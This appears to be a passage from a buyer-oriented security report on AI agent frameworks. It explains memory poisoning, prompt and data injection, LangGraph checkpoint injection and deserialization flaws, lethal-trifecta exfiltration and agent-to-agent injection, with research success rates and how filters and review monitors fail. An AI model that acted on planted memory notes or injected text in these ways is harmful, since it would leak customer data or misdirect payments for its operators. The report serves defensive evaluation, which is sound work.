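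Often a label is what keeps one customer's data separate from another's. LangGraph's package description calls threads essential for chat applications that serve several customers, because each thread has its own ID and state. But the ID only identifies a conversation, so the buyer's own code has to check that the person asking for a thread is entitled to see it. If the code accepts any ID a caller supplies, a customer who learns another customer's thread ID can open that conversation. Long-term memory has the same weakness if developers put everyone's entries in one namespace, which is the label that groups entries in the store. Giving each customer a separate database and credential costs more to run, but it protects the data even if a developer forgets a check.

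### What two frameworks save by default

LangGraph's default memory settings depend on how the buyer runs it. With the library, developers choose whether to add checkpoints, a long-term store or both. LangChain's Agent Server, which runs LangGraph agents as a service, sets up both automatically. A team that moves a prototype from the library to the server may start keeping customer data without changing its own code.

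| Framework | Setting | What happens if nobody changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph library (undated) | Checkpoints | The framework saves none until the developer adds a component for them |
| LangGraph library (undated) | Long-term store | The framework has none until the developer adds one |
| LangGraph's in-memory component (undated) | Lifetime of checkpoints | A restart erases them |
| LangGraph Agent Server (undated) | Checkpoints and long-term store | The server sets up both |
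| LangGraph (June 2026) | Unregistered data types in a checkpoint | The framework logs a warning and loads them |
| Claude Agent SDK (undated) | Session transcripts | The library writes them to the local disk |
| Claude Agent SDK (undated) | Instructions and memory | The library loads them from two folders |

For production, LangChain recommends storage that survives a restart. This is sensible, since an agent waiting for a payment approval should not lose the request. But data that used to disappear at each restart now stays until someone removes it. A buyer comparing other frameworks can fill in the same rows from the documentation for the version it will install, and should add the retention period and where traces are sent.

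### How memory poisoning works

Memory poisoning can unfold over weeks. Suppose the agent reads an email from an attacker posing as the printing supplier, which says that invoices should always go through a particular payment tool. When the session ends, the framework summarises it and stores a note that the supplier prefers this tool. A month later, a different clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier. The framework retrieves the note, and the agent uses the tool the attacker chose.

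By then, the email is no longer in the context, because closing the first session removed it. The note remains and now looks like the company's own record. The second clerk never saw the email and has little reason to question a payment that matches the agent's notes. A filter that inspects incoming emails can't help at this point either, because there is no incoming email to inspect.

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a hostile note in an agent's memory affects which tool it chooses. They took 36 real tools from each of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and created a safe and a risky version of each tool. They then wrote a preference for the risky version into the agent's memory, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. With the conversation cleared, any change in the agent's choice had to come from memory. They tested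 GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The agents chose the risky tool in 97.2 to 100 percent of trials when the hostile note was stored, and never when there was no note or a harmless one. In a second test, the note changed the order of steps in 52.8 to 69.4 percent of trials, such as by putting a transfer before the audit it depended on. The effect also spread to unrelated tasks and was still present after more than 30 rounds. When the researchers corrected an agent in writing, it returned to the risky tool on later tasks in every trial, so telling an agent to stop is a poor remedy while the note remains stored.

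The experiment's design made parts of the attack easier than they would be in practice. The system prompt included a sentence telling the models to put stored preferences ahead of the default guidelines, although they still chose the risky tool in at least 94.4 percent of trials without that sentence. The researchers also wrote the hostile note directly into memory. When a summariser processed the text first, only 61 to 64 percent of the notes survived, but all of those worked. A warning label on the risky tool made no difference, and the attack still succeeded in 91.7 to 100 percent of trials when the note was hidden among 100 harmless ones.

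All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But a model with memory is supposed to follow a stored preference for a tool, and even a better model cannot tell from the wording alone whether a clerk or a stranger expressed it. The framework therefore has to record where the preference came from.

The researchers also stored system rules and user preferences separately and told the models that the rules take priority. On LangChain, this reduced the attack's success rate to 8.3 percent for GPT-5 mini and 2.8 percent for Claude, but only to 63.9 percent for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, Claude still chose the risky tool in 58.3 percent of trials and Gemini in all of them. Separate storage helps, but it still relies on the model to apply the rule, and the models often followed the preference even when they received both.

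The form of memory matters too. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants a dormant instruction in an assistant's memory. When the user discusses a subject such as health or tax in a later session, the instruction is meant to make the assistant send private details to the attacker. The benchmark's creators found that undefended agents were just as vulnerable after 100 harmless sessions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded without a defence.

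| Model | List of notes in the prompt | Facts extracted by a model | Search over stored text | Recent conversation kept in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35% | 5% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 5% | 60% | 75% |

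Memory that keeps the original text was usually more dangerous, which fits the finding that summaries drop some hostile notes. It was also more useful. GPT-5.4 scored 99 percent on harmless memory tasks with either form of stored text, 77 percent with extracted facts and 49 percent with a list of notes. Vendors therefore have a good reason to choose the riskier design, and buyers should find out which design a product uses. The zeros for two models are encouraging, but a hosted vendor may change the model, and the same memory would then be open to attack again.

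### The LangGraph checkpoint flaws

Poisoned notes work through the model, but attackers can also use stored data to attack the framework directly. In June 2026 the security company Check Point described a way to take over servers running LangGraph by combining two flaws in LangGraph's checkpoint system. A third flaw affected another storage option. The dates and version numbers come from Porat (2026), *From SQLi to RCE*, and Check Point's summary.

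| Flaw | Affected part | Fixed in | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Checkpoint search in SQLite, a database kept in a local file | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Checkpoint search in Redis, another data store | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Loading of saved checkpoints | langgraph 1.0.10 and langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

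The search flaw involved `get_state_history()`, which retrieves an agent's earlier checkpoints and accepts a filter. The SQLite and Redis components inserted parts of that filter into the database query without treating them strictly as data. If an application let users supply the filter, they could change the query itself. This well-known type of flaw is called SQL injection.

The loading flaw came from the assumption that only the framework writes checkpoints. LangGraph saves the agent's state as encoded Python objects and rebuilds them when it loads a checkpoint. It rebuilt any type of object specified in the saved data, including types that can run commands, which is unsafe if anyone else can supply the data. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), treated the flaw as a secondary risk because an attacker would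 first need write access to the checkpoint store.

The search flaw removed that obstacle by giving an outsider control over what the database query returned. LangGraph loaded the result as if it were one of its own checkpoints, and the attacker could then run code on the server without permission to write to the database. According to Check Point, the attacker could obtain the agent's API keys, every past conversation and any customer records the agent had handled, and could move on to other systems in the company's network. Labels such as thread IDs give no protection at that point, because the attacker controls the program that reads them.

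Only LangGraph applications that stored checkpoints in SQLite or Redis and let users control the filter were exposed. LangChain's managed service was not affected because it uses PostgreSQL.

Severity scores were a poor guide to this risk. The Hacker News' *LangGraph Flaw Chain Exposes Self-Hosted AI Agents to Remote Code Execution* lists 7.3 out of 10 for the SQLite flaw and 6.8 for the loading flaw. Both are below 9, where the "critical" band begins, so a team that rushes only critical fixes would have left both for later. LangChain wrote in March that it knew of no practical way to exploit the loading flaw in existing deployments and had no evidence that anyone had done so. According to Porat, the December fix breaks the chain, which is consistent with LangChain's statement for servers that had the fix. An exposed server without it was still open to the combined attack. Check Point sells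 security products for AI agents, but LangChain confirmed and fixed the flaws.

The March fix added a strict mode that loads only approved types of object, but the buyer has to switch it on. By default, according to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the framework logs a warning about an unregistered type and loads it anyway. Even with strict mode on, some storage components do not support the list of approved types, and a developer's custom loading code can bypass it.

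A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a user named sog asked on LangChain's forum why a setting meant to approve a data type had no effect. Another user looked at the source code and replied that no such setting existed. A reviewer should ask for a test in which the framework rejects an unapproved type, because a line in a configuration file is weak evidence that the framework enforces it.

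In July, OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) described another loading flaw, this time in the handling of a different data format. It affects the default loading code for PostgreSQL as well as SQLite. The fix is in langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1, so the version that fixed the March flaw is no longer recent enough. OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) had reported a similar problem the previous November, and OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) reported one in the cache in February. Four advisories in nine months concern the same design choice of rebuilding program objects from stored data.

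LangChain's *JsonPlusSerializer* carries a warning that anyone who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code. A buyer should treat write access to that database as control of the agent's server and grant it only to the agent's own service. Other products also accept saved state too readily. The three coding agents, for example, accepted forged session records.

### Defences for stored memory

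Most defences for agents check the agent's actions much more than its memory. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers published up to March 2026 and compared twelve defence systems. Eleven at least partly controlled tool use, but none protected the integrity of stored memory. That is partly because the comparison left out A-MemGuard, a defence built for memory. However, A-MemGuard did little in Jiang and colleagues' tests. When Kimi-K2.5 searched stored text, the attack succeeded 70 percent of the time with their version of A-MemGuard and 80 percent without it.

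Two later systems try to fill the gap by recording where each memory came from. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) starts from the observation that a digital signature is not enough, because it proves only who wrote an entry. If the agent summarises a hostile web page, the summary carries the agent's own valid signature.

MemLineage adds a list to each memory entry showing which earlier entries it drew on and, with a weight between 0 and 1, how strongly each one influenced it. If an earlier entry came from an untrusted source and its weight is above a set threshold, the new entry inherits the untrusted label. The agent can still use the new entry to answer questions. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending an email, a gate checks the entries behind the proposal and blocks the action if any of them carries the label.

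In a scripted test with three types of attack, MemLineage stopped all three, signatures alone stopped one, and an undefended agent stopped none. The script fixed the weights in advance, so this shows that the rule works when the weights are right. In tests with live models, an untrusted document led gpt-5.3-codex to take the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent. MemLineage added less than a millisecond of computing time per operation, which is negligible compared with a call to a model.

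The label can be lost over a long chain of summaries. In one test, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30 percent with each step. At the fifth step it was about 0.22, below the threshold of 0.30, so MemLineage dropped the label and treated the entry as trusted. A threshold of 0.10 would have kept the label. A buyer who tests only one round of summarising could easily choose a threshold that is too high.

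MemLineage also has a permissive default, which treats a new entry as trusted if the agent fails to record its source. A strict mode refuses sensitive actions based on such entries, including legitimate ones. For example, a clerk who had stored the instruction "email the payment summary to the finance director every Friday" would have to confirm it again or link it to a trusted source.

The alternatives can block more legitimate work. Ouyang and Hou modelled a rule that blocks every sensitive action once untrusted content is in the context. In a test that mixed trusted and untrusted information, it blocked all 13 legitimate actions. A finer rule, which checked each detail of an action separately, allowed nine of the 13, in some cases by replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted record. The accounts department could, for example, take the bank account number from the approved supplier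 file whenever an email gives a different one.

PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a stricter separation. The model that plans and acts never reads untrusted memory directly. A second model, which has no tools, reads that memory and passes back a reference to the contents. The agent must pass a confirmation gate before it can read those contents or use them in a sensitive action. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and either a person or another model decides whether to approve the request.

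The researchers proved two properties and checked the proofs by computer. First, the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it for that tool. Second, if the user types the same things in two runs and the gate displays and decides the same things, the agent behaves identically in both, whatever else the untrusted memory contains. An attacker therefore has to get something past the gate, where it leaves a record.

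The proofs assume that the gate's decisions are correct and that the software follows the design. Approvals are also broad. Once a clerk approves a supplier's address for the email tool, the agent can reuse the address with that tool at any time and for any purpose, even if the clerk meant to approve only one invoice query.

On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when a model made the decisions at the gate. The benchmark has 20 attack cases per configuration, so the true success rate could again be as high as 16 percent. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without a defence, so its result doesn't show whether the gate helped. With a gate that approved everything, attacks still succeeded only 0 to 10 percent of the time on the four main models, so much of the protection seems to come from the separation itself.

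The main drawback is that harmless requests get refused. When the four main models each made the decisions for their own agent, they wrongly rejected 9 to 14 percent of harmless requests. Two small models used as cheaper reviewers rejected 8 to 32 percent. With one of these reviewers, Kimi-K2.5's main usefulness score was 50, compared with 90 when the decisions were perfect. The larger reviewer was not consistently better, so a buyer would have to test the agent and reviewer models it intends to use together.

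Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to review requests, but they counted between 0.8 and 1.04 requests to the gate per harmless test task. Reviewing about one request per task could cause approval fatigue, and PerMIT's guarantee depends on the reviewers' decisions.

PerMIT can reduce the burden by sharing approvals, so that once enough users have approved an entry, others can use it without approving it themselves. In a simulation with 120 users, this cut the approvals required of each user by 38 percent. In a live test with AI agents, none of the 12 planted hostile entries gained enough approvals to be shared. The risk depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy and independence, and copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. Sharing also weakens the separation between customers, so a buyer should know whether a vendor pools memory across accounts.

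### One deletion request through every store

Suppose a sales representative at the printing supplier asks the company to delete her personal details. The company agrees to delete them everywhere except on the invoices it has to keep. Her name and phone number are in emails that the clerk's agent has read.

The company should remove her emails from the mailbox first, because otherwise the agent can read them again and recreate whatever the company deletes elsewhere. The company should also pause the agent's scheduled runs, since a run that resumes from an old checkpoint brings the old data back into the context and may write it to long-term memory again.

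Anthropic's library stores session transcripts on the disk of the machine that ran the agent, so the company may have to search several laptops and servers. Checkpoints are harder to find because LangGraph organises them by thread, and you can't tell from a thread ID who is mentioned in the conversation. Unless the company keeps its own list of who is mentioned in each thread, it has to search the contents. Deleting a thread also deletes the saved state of any unfinished work, such as a payment awaiting approval, so someone has to complete or cancel that work first.

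The entries in long-term memory may be filed under the clerks who dealt with her. Some may not contain her name, such as a note that "the contact at the printer is on leave until May", so a search for her name would miss them. A record of sources like MemLineage's could lead from her original email to such a note, if the agent recorded the link.

A colleague may have added her phone number to the instruction file, which is loaded into every session, and earlier versions of the file may still contain it. The search index needs separate treatment because it holds copies of documents. Deleting a document from the shared drive may leave its passages in the index until the next import, or longer if the import only adds new material.

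Logs and traces, the last store, may be outside the company's control. If the vendor or a monitoring service holds them, the company has to request deletion or wait for the retention period to end. Backups of all six stores raise the same problem, and restoring a backup can bring deleted data back.

The security measures can keep some of her data. MemLineage's log is append-only, so after a deletion it still holds a digital fingerprint of the entry and a marker that the entry is gone. PerMIT logs each approval with the exact value, which could be her email address. If her details had entered a shared memory, other users might also have kept approved copies. Before the first deletion request arrives, the company should decide how long it needs these records to investigate an attack.

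## How does the framework treat content from outside?

The clerk's agent has to read messages from people outside the company, so another hostile email can arrive even after a poisoned note is deleted from the agent's memory. The framework's trust posture determines how much harm such a message can do.

### One stream for instructions and data

A language model processes everything in its context, from the system prompt to the supplier's email, as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The framework can put markers between these parts, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text after one marker as an order and the text after another as information. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* contrasts this with an operating system, where the hardware keeps ordinary programs out of the system's core.

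Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a retrieved document. This training makes a model more likely to respect the markers but does not guarantee that it will. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel of the security company Pillar Security calls this an unsolved architectural problem.

Even a perfect separator would not be enough, because users sometimes want the agent to follow outside instructions. If the clerk writes "do what the printer's email asks", the email's request becomes part of the job. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines security by context. An action is secure only if the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorised, the action serves that objective, the instructions behind it come from an authenticated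 source, and information flows only where permissions allow. To check the source, a framework would have to know which piece of text led the model to propose the action. The model's output is not a reliable guide to this, so the framework can only estimate it.

Attackers have begun to use the weakness. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study that found injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They ranged from pranks to attempted data theft, and malicious attempts rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost one percent of the prompts it observed. Both figures count attempts, so they do not show how many agents followed the injected instructions.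 SC Media adds that the best-known successful attacks are still research demonstrations.

### Four trust postures

A framework can treat everything in the context as trusted, label or filter outside content, require approval after the agent has read it, or separate privileges so that outside content cannot determine the agent's actions. Many products combine these approaches.

The simplest approach is to trust all outside content, which is the default in any library that adds no protection of its own. The framework places the email in the context, and the model decides what to do with it. This doesn't slow the agent or make it less useful, but the model's training is the only protection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) measured that protection in a public competition, in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648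 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Participants could see the whole conversation, which an outsider usually can't, but an attacker can send many emails, and even at 0.5 percent, one attempt in 200 works. The model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer.

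Other tests found larger differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted hostile text in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2 percent of trials. An instruction not to carry out fixes lowered the rate to zero for most models, but Llama still ran the command in 30 percent of trials. If a framework treats all outside content as trusted, the buyer therefore depends on the chosen model to resist planted commands.

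Labelling and filtering are meant to help the model handle outside text safely. A label shows where text came from, for example by enclosing an email in markers that the system prompt describes as data. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that scans incoming text for signs of an injection. Both are fairly easy to add, but a label works only if the model treats the labelled text accordingly, and a filter mostly catches familiar wording. In tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected 326 of 935 standard injection attempts, or 35 percent.

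Filters also block legitimate work. Siu and colleagues give the example of a rule against the words "delete file", which stops both an attack and an ordinary clean-up. Attackers can keep rewording a message until it passes. SC Media cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers bypassed all 12 defences they tried. A vendor's detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who adapts.

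With the third posture, the framework records that outside content has entered the context and requires approval for sensitive actions from then on. This can stop an attack even when the model is fooled, provided that the person asked for approval recognises the action as wrong. The drawback is greatest for an agent that reads email. Almost every session contains outside content, so almost every sensitive action needs approval, which again leads to approval fatigue.

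The approval prompt may also contain too little information. Choi and colleagues found that Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked before clicking but did not say which part of the page it would click. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI showed the command, but with an explanation based on the attacker's false information. A better prompt would show the action, its target and the source of each value using the framework's own records rather than the model's explanation, as PerMIT's confirmation gate does.

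Separating privileges prevents any model that reads outside content from choosing actions. In the "dual LLM" design, a planning model calls the tools, and a second model without tools reads the email and returns only values, such as an invoice number. PerMIT divides the work in much the same way for memory. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also tracks where each value came from, and ordinary program code then checks whether a value may be used in a particular action. If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the second model may try to follow it but has no tool to do so.

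This is the strongest of the four postures, and it restricts the agent the most. If a clerk asks the agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox", the planning model has almost nothing to plan from, because the details are in emails it isn't allowed to read. Someone also has to write the rules for each tool, and the second model can still return a false value. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent product had yet adopted either design.

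A buyer can apply part of the idea with existing software. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend refusing every tool call by default, having a policy engine outside the model evaluate each one, and sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is. These measures limit the actions that hostile text can cause, but they do not keep the text away from the model.

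### Agent data injection

Most of these defences try to stop outside text from acting as an instruction. Choi and colleagues examined attacks that use false facts instead of instructions, which they call agent data injection. An email to the accounts department might imitate the format the framework uses to present messages to the model. The model could then read it as two emails, the second apparently from the finance director and giving a new bank account for the printing supplier. The agent would pay the invoice the clerk asked it to pay, but send the money to the wrong account.

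The attack works because a single tool result mixes data that deserves different levels of trust. The mail service supplies the sender's address and the message ID, while the sender writes the subject and body. Only punctuation separates these fields. An ordinary program splits them by exact rules, but a model estimates where each one ends and often accepts a fake boundary that a program would reject. Escaping special characters, a standard protection for databases, is therefore much less effective here.

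The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases. The attacks succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time on structured data such as emails and calendar entries, and 33.3 to 100 percent of the time on web pages. Removing every suspicious character from outside text cut these rates sharply but also damaged web addresses and file paths that the models needed. On web pages, accuracy on harmless tasks fell from at least 97.8 percent to between 67.2 and 80.6 percent.

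The attacks also worked on real products. They could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click a purchase button while summarising product reviews. They could make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run a stranger's command because it appeared to come from a project's maintainer, or accept unreviewed code because of a forged record that they had already reviewed it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the click attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

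Choi and colleagues compared defences by running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, with 108 data injection attacks. The table shows how many of the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
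| IsolateGPT | Fixes the plan before the agent reads outside content | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A model without tools reads outside content | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against written policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

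Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with no added defence, and at most 0.7 percent under any of these defences. A vendor that tests only for such instructions could report an almost perfect score for an agent that accepts false facts half the time. These low rates also come from a fixed set of 935 known attacks, whereas the competition's participants adapted theirs.

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks, since a false sender's name contains no instruction to detect. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of them because the agent was still doing the task the user had set. It referred the other 14 to a person but identified the real problem in only one, so its warnings could have misled the reviewer. In CaMeL's normal mode, a programming error removed the source labels from some values, which let attacks through.

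CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without any defence. Random labels and Progent kept the completion rate above 80 percent but let more than a fifth of the attacks through. The comparison covers one model from December 2025, so results may differ for a newer one. The attacker has to know the format of the agent's data, but can often learn it by running the same product.

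A buyer can protect the most important facts without adopting any of these systems. Taking bank account numbers from the approved supplier file protects against false facts in both emails and memory, and ordinary code can read the sender's address directly from the mail server. The destination of a payment then no longer depends on how the model interprets the email.

### The lethal trifecta in a customer email agent

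The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Together, these let an attacker steal data by writing to the agent. SC Media observes that deployed agents often have all three because the most useful tasks require them.

An agent handling the company's customer service might read incoming email, look up orders in the customer database and send replies. An outsider's email could contain instructions to look up other customers and include their addresses in the reply. If the agent followed them, access checks would not block it, because its ordinary work requires permission for each of these steps.

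The company can't remove the untrusted content, because the agent has to read customers' email. Accepting only known senders would help a little, but a customer can be dishonest, and a criminal can take over a customer's mailbox.

Access to private data is easier to reduce. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends applying the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, so that forbidden records never enter the context. Here, the framework could take the sender's verified address from the mail server and retrieve only that customer's orders. A sender whose attack succeeded would then see only their own records. Program code has to match the address to the customer, because data injection could mislead the model about who sent the email.

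The company can remove the agent's ability to send messages more completely than any other capability. If the agent only drafts replies, an employee sees each one before it goes out. This review takes staff time and means answers are no longer instant, and the employee still has to notice when a draft contains someone else's data.

Removing the email tool may leave the agent other ways to send data out. Penligent, summarising Willison, also counts web requests, links, image downloads and webhooks as external communication. An agent that cannot send email might still disclose data by requesting an image from an attacker's server. The company therefore has to restrict the agent's network access as well as its tool list.

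Data can leave an agent by some routes that the customer cannot see. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (September 2026) reported that Check Point had found a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. The channel ran through an internal service shared by code-execution environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched information from a victim's linked Gmail account and passed it to the attacker, while the victim's conversation looked normal. A customer could not have found this channel in a list of tools, but could have limited the loss by linking fewer accounts.

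If the company needs automatic replies, it can split the work between two components. The first reads the email and returns only an order number and one of several fixed categories. The second looks up the order and sends a standard reply to the address on file. Neither component has all three capabilities, which follows the AWS and SANS guidance. The first must not pass on free text, since that would carry the attacker's words to the second.

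Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of the trifecta's properties in one session without human approval. Fogel considers this a helpful rule of thumb but warns that researchers have shown attacks that need only two. For example, an agent that reads email and issues refunds can lose money without access to any private data. SC Media's version of the rule covers this case because its third property is any change to outside systems, which includes a refund. That wider version is better for a procurement review.

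### Check Point's eleven flaws in six frameworks

At the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, Check Point's Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal presented evidence that reading outside content can be unsafe even for an agent with no way to send data or run commands. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026), they discussed eleven flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

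A framework also opens files and saves, reloads and searches the model's output without any tool call, so a tool list does not cover the code that does this. If that code handles hostile text unsafely, an attacker can gain the permissions of the framework's process, which may include access to every credential the agent uses.

In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal explains that CrewAI's flaw came from an older software library it used to extract text from PDF files. The library also processed images, fonts and compressed data in the file, and it contained a vulnerable parser from 2005. Having the agent read a malicious PDF was enough to expose that parser to attack. The model did not have to follow any instruction, so training it could not have prevented the attack.

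In LangChain, the problem arose when the framework saved and reloaded its state. Tal's description matches a flaw that Porat had reported in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), injected text could lead the model to produce output that resembled one of LangChain's internal objects. The framework saved this output without marking it as ordinary data and later rebuilt it as a trusted object. Tech Newsday's *Critical LangChain flaw exposes secrets across millions of AI agent deployments* reports that the flaw was in LangChain's core package and required no third-party tools. LangChain fixed it in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. Tal describes the result as remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the server. The earlier report more cautiously described this as possible in some scenarios.

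In Microsoft Agent Framework, the attack could pass from one user to another. Hostile content from one user's session could enter a checkpoint. When a second user returned to an earlier point in the session, the framework loaded the checkpoint and ran the attacker's code. Microsoft paid a $10,000 bounty and changed how the framework saves its state. Microsoft had not yet released the framework for general use, so the flaw probably exposed few production systems.

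Google's ADK included a development assistant that could write files. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, reports that the assistant did not appear in the list of applications and had no authentication by default. A standard deployment command published it to the cloud, where anyone who could reach it could run code and read API keys and Google Cloud credentials. Google first disputed that this was a bug, then made changes that Callahan describes as a partial fix.

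Two of these examples need no prompt injection. A stranger could call the ADK assistant directly, and the attack on LangGraph's checkpoints went through an ordinary search filter. The eleven flaws therefore show that a review of prompts and tools misses part of the attack surface, but not all of them show that injected text is dangerous. Tal reports 21 findings for the whole project, which also covered the internet company Cloudflare.

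Other evidence supports Check Point's conclusion. Microsoft's advisories describe two flaws in Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. An attacker could run code through the search filter of one memory store, and a file-transfer function let the agent write to any location on the machine. Forkast lists cases in PraisonAI and Langroid, which ran code written by the model without adequate checks. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports a related group of flaws, in which products from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted forged tool calls that no model had made. Callahan also mentions research in which the rate of compromised agents varied 2.6-fold between frameworks.

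Tal says most of the flaws were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check. Until a fix arrives, the buyer depends on the protections around the framework. Even a summarising agent with no tools needs its whole process sandboxed, and it should not run on a server that holds the company's payment credentials.

### Trust between agents in Google's ADK repository

Outside text can also gain authority by passing through another agent. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes a flaw that Pillar Security found in the automation Google used to manage contributions to ADK's public repository. The flaw was not in the framework's code, so companies that build agents with ADK did not inherit it.

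Google ran two kinds of agent there. One sorted code changes proposed by the public, and could add labels and comments. A more powerful one reviewed code and acted on instructions, but only when a trusted member of the project requested this in a comment. The sorting agent posted its comments from a trusted user account. If an outsider's text caused it to write a comment in the right form, that comment would pass the check on the second agent.

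In another case of the confused deputy problem, the check worked as designed but established only which account had posted the comment. The text itself came from a stranger, and the framework kept no record of where it came from.

Lisichkin reproduced the behavior in a copy of Google's setup. The sorting agent ignored the first attempts but complied when the request looked like a normal part of the project's procedure. An attacker could then have obtained a credential for editing comments and submitting reviews, and used it to fabricate a record showing that a person had requested a review and an agent had approved the code.

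Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code, but it did make the repository's automation more secure. Google was right that the attack could not change ADK by itself, but maintainers use such reviews to decide what to accept, so a forged approval weakens the check Google was relying on.

Within days of the first discovery, Google had added another pair of agents with a similar weakness. Anyone could get the first agent to analyse a reported problem, and its comment could trigger the second, which wrote code and ran with a Google Cloud key. A filter limited the second agent to two programs, but one of these could start others. Lisichkin could not determine how much access the exposed credentials gave and did not assume the worst. Google has since mitigated this problem too. Pillar calls the case the first practical example of one agent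 attacking another in a production environment, but it ran its tests in its own copy and reports no damage to ADK.

The same arrangement could arise in the accounts department. If the email agent posts messages from a clerk's account, and a payment agent acts on any message from a clerk, a supplier can send the payment agent instructions by email. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and letting an agent start a more powerful one only through a control that injected text cannot forge. For payments, that control could be a clerk's approval in the accounting system, where the email agent has no account.

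### Inputs that the documentation should classify

Siu and colleagues divide sources into authenticated ones, such as signed-in users, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages and external files. A vendor's documentation should classify every kind of input this way, because a statement that the product "treats external content as untrusted" does not define what counts as external.

| Input | Who can influence it | What the documentation should state |
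|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Employees, customers or anonymous visitors | How the framework identifies them, and whether one user's text can enter another's session |
| **Web pages** | Anyone who can publish or comment on them | Whether their text can lead to tool calls, and which addresses the agent may open |
| **Files** | Anyone who can create or edit them | Which files load automatically, and what software opens them |
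| **Tool results** | The tool's operator, and anyone whose text the tool returns | Which fields the service generates, and which contain outside text |
| **Tool descriptions** | The tool's publisher, including after installation | Whether a changed description needs new approval |
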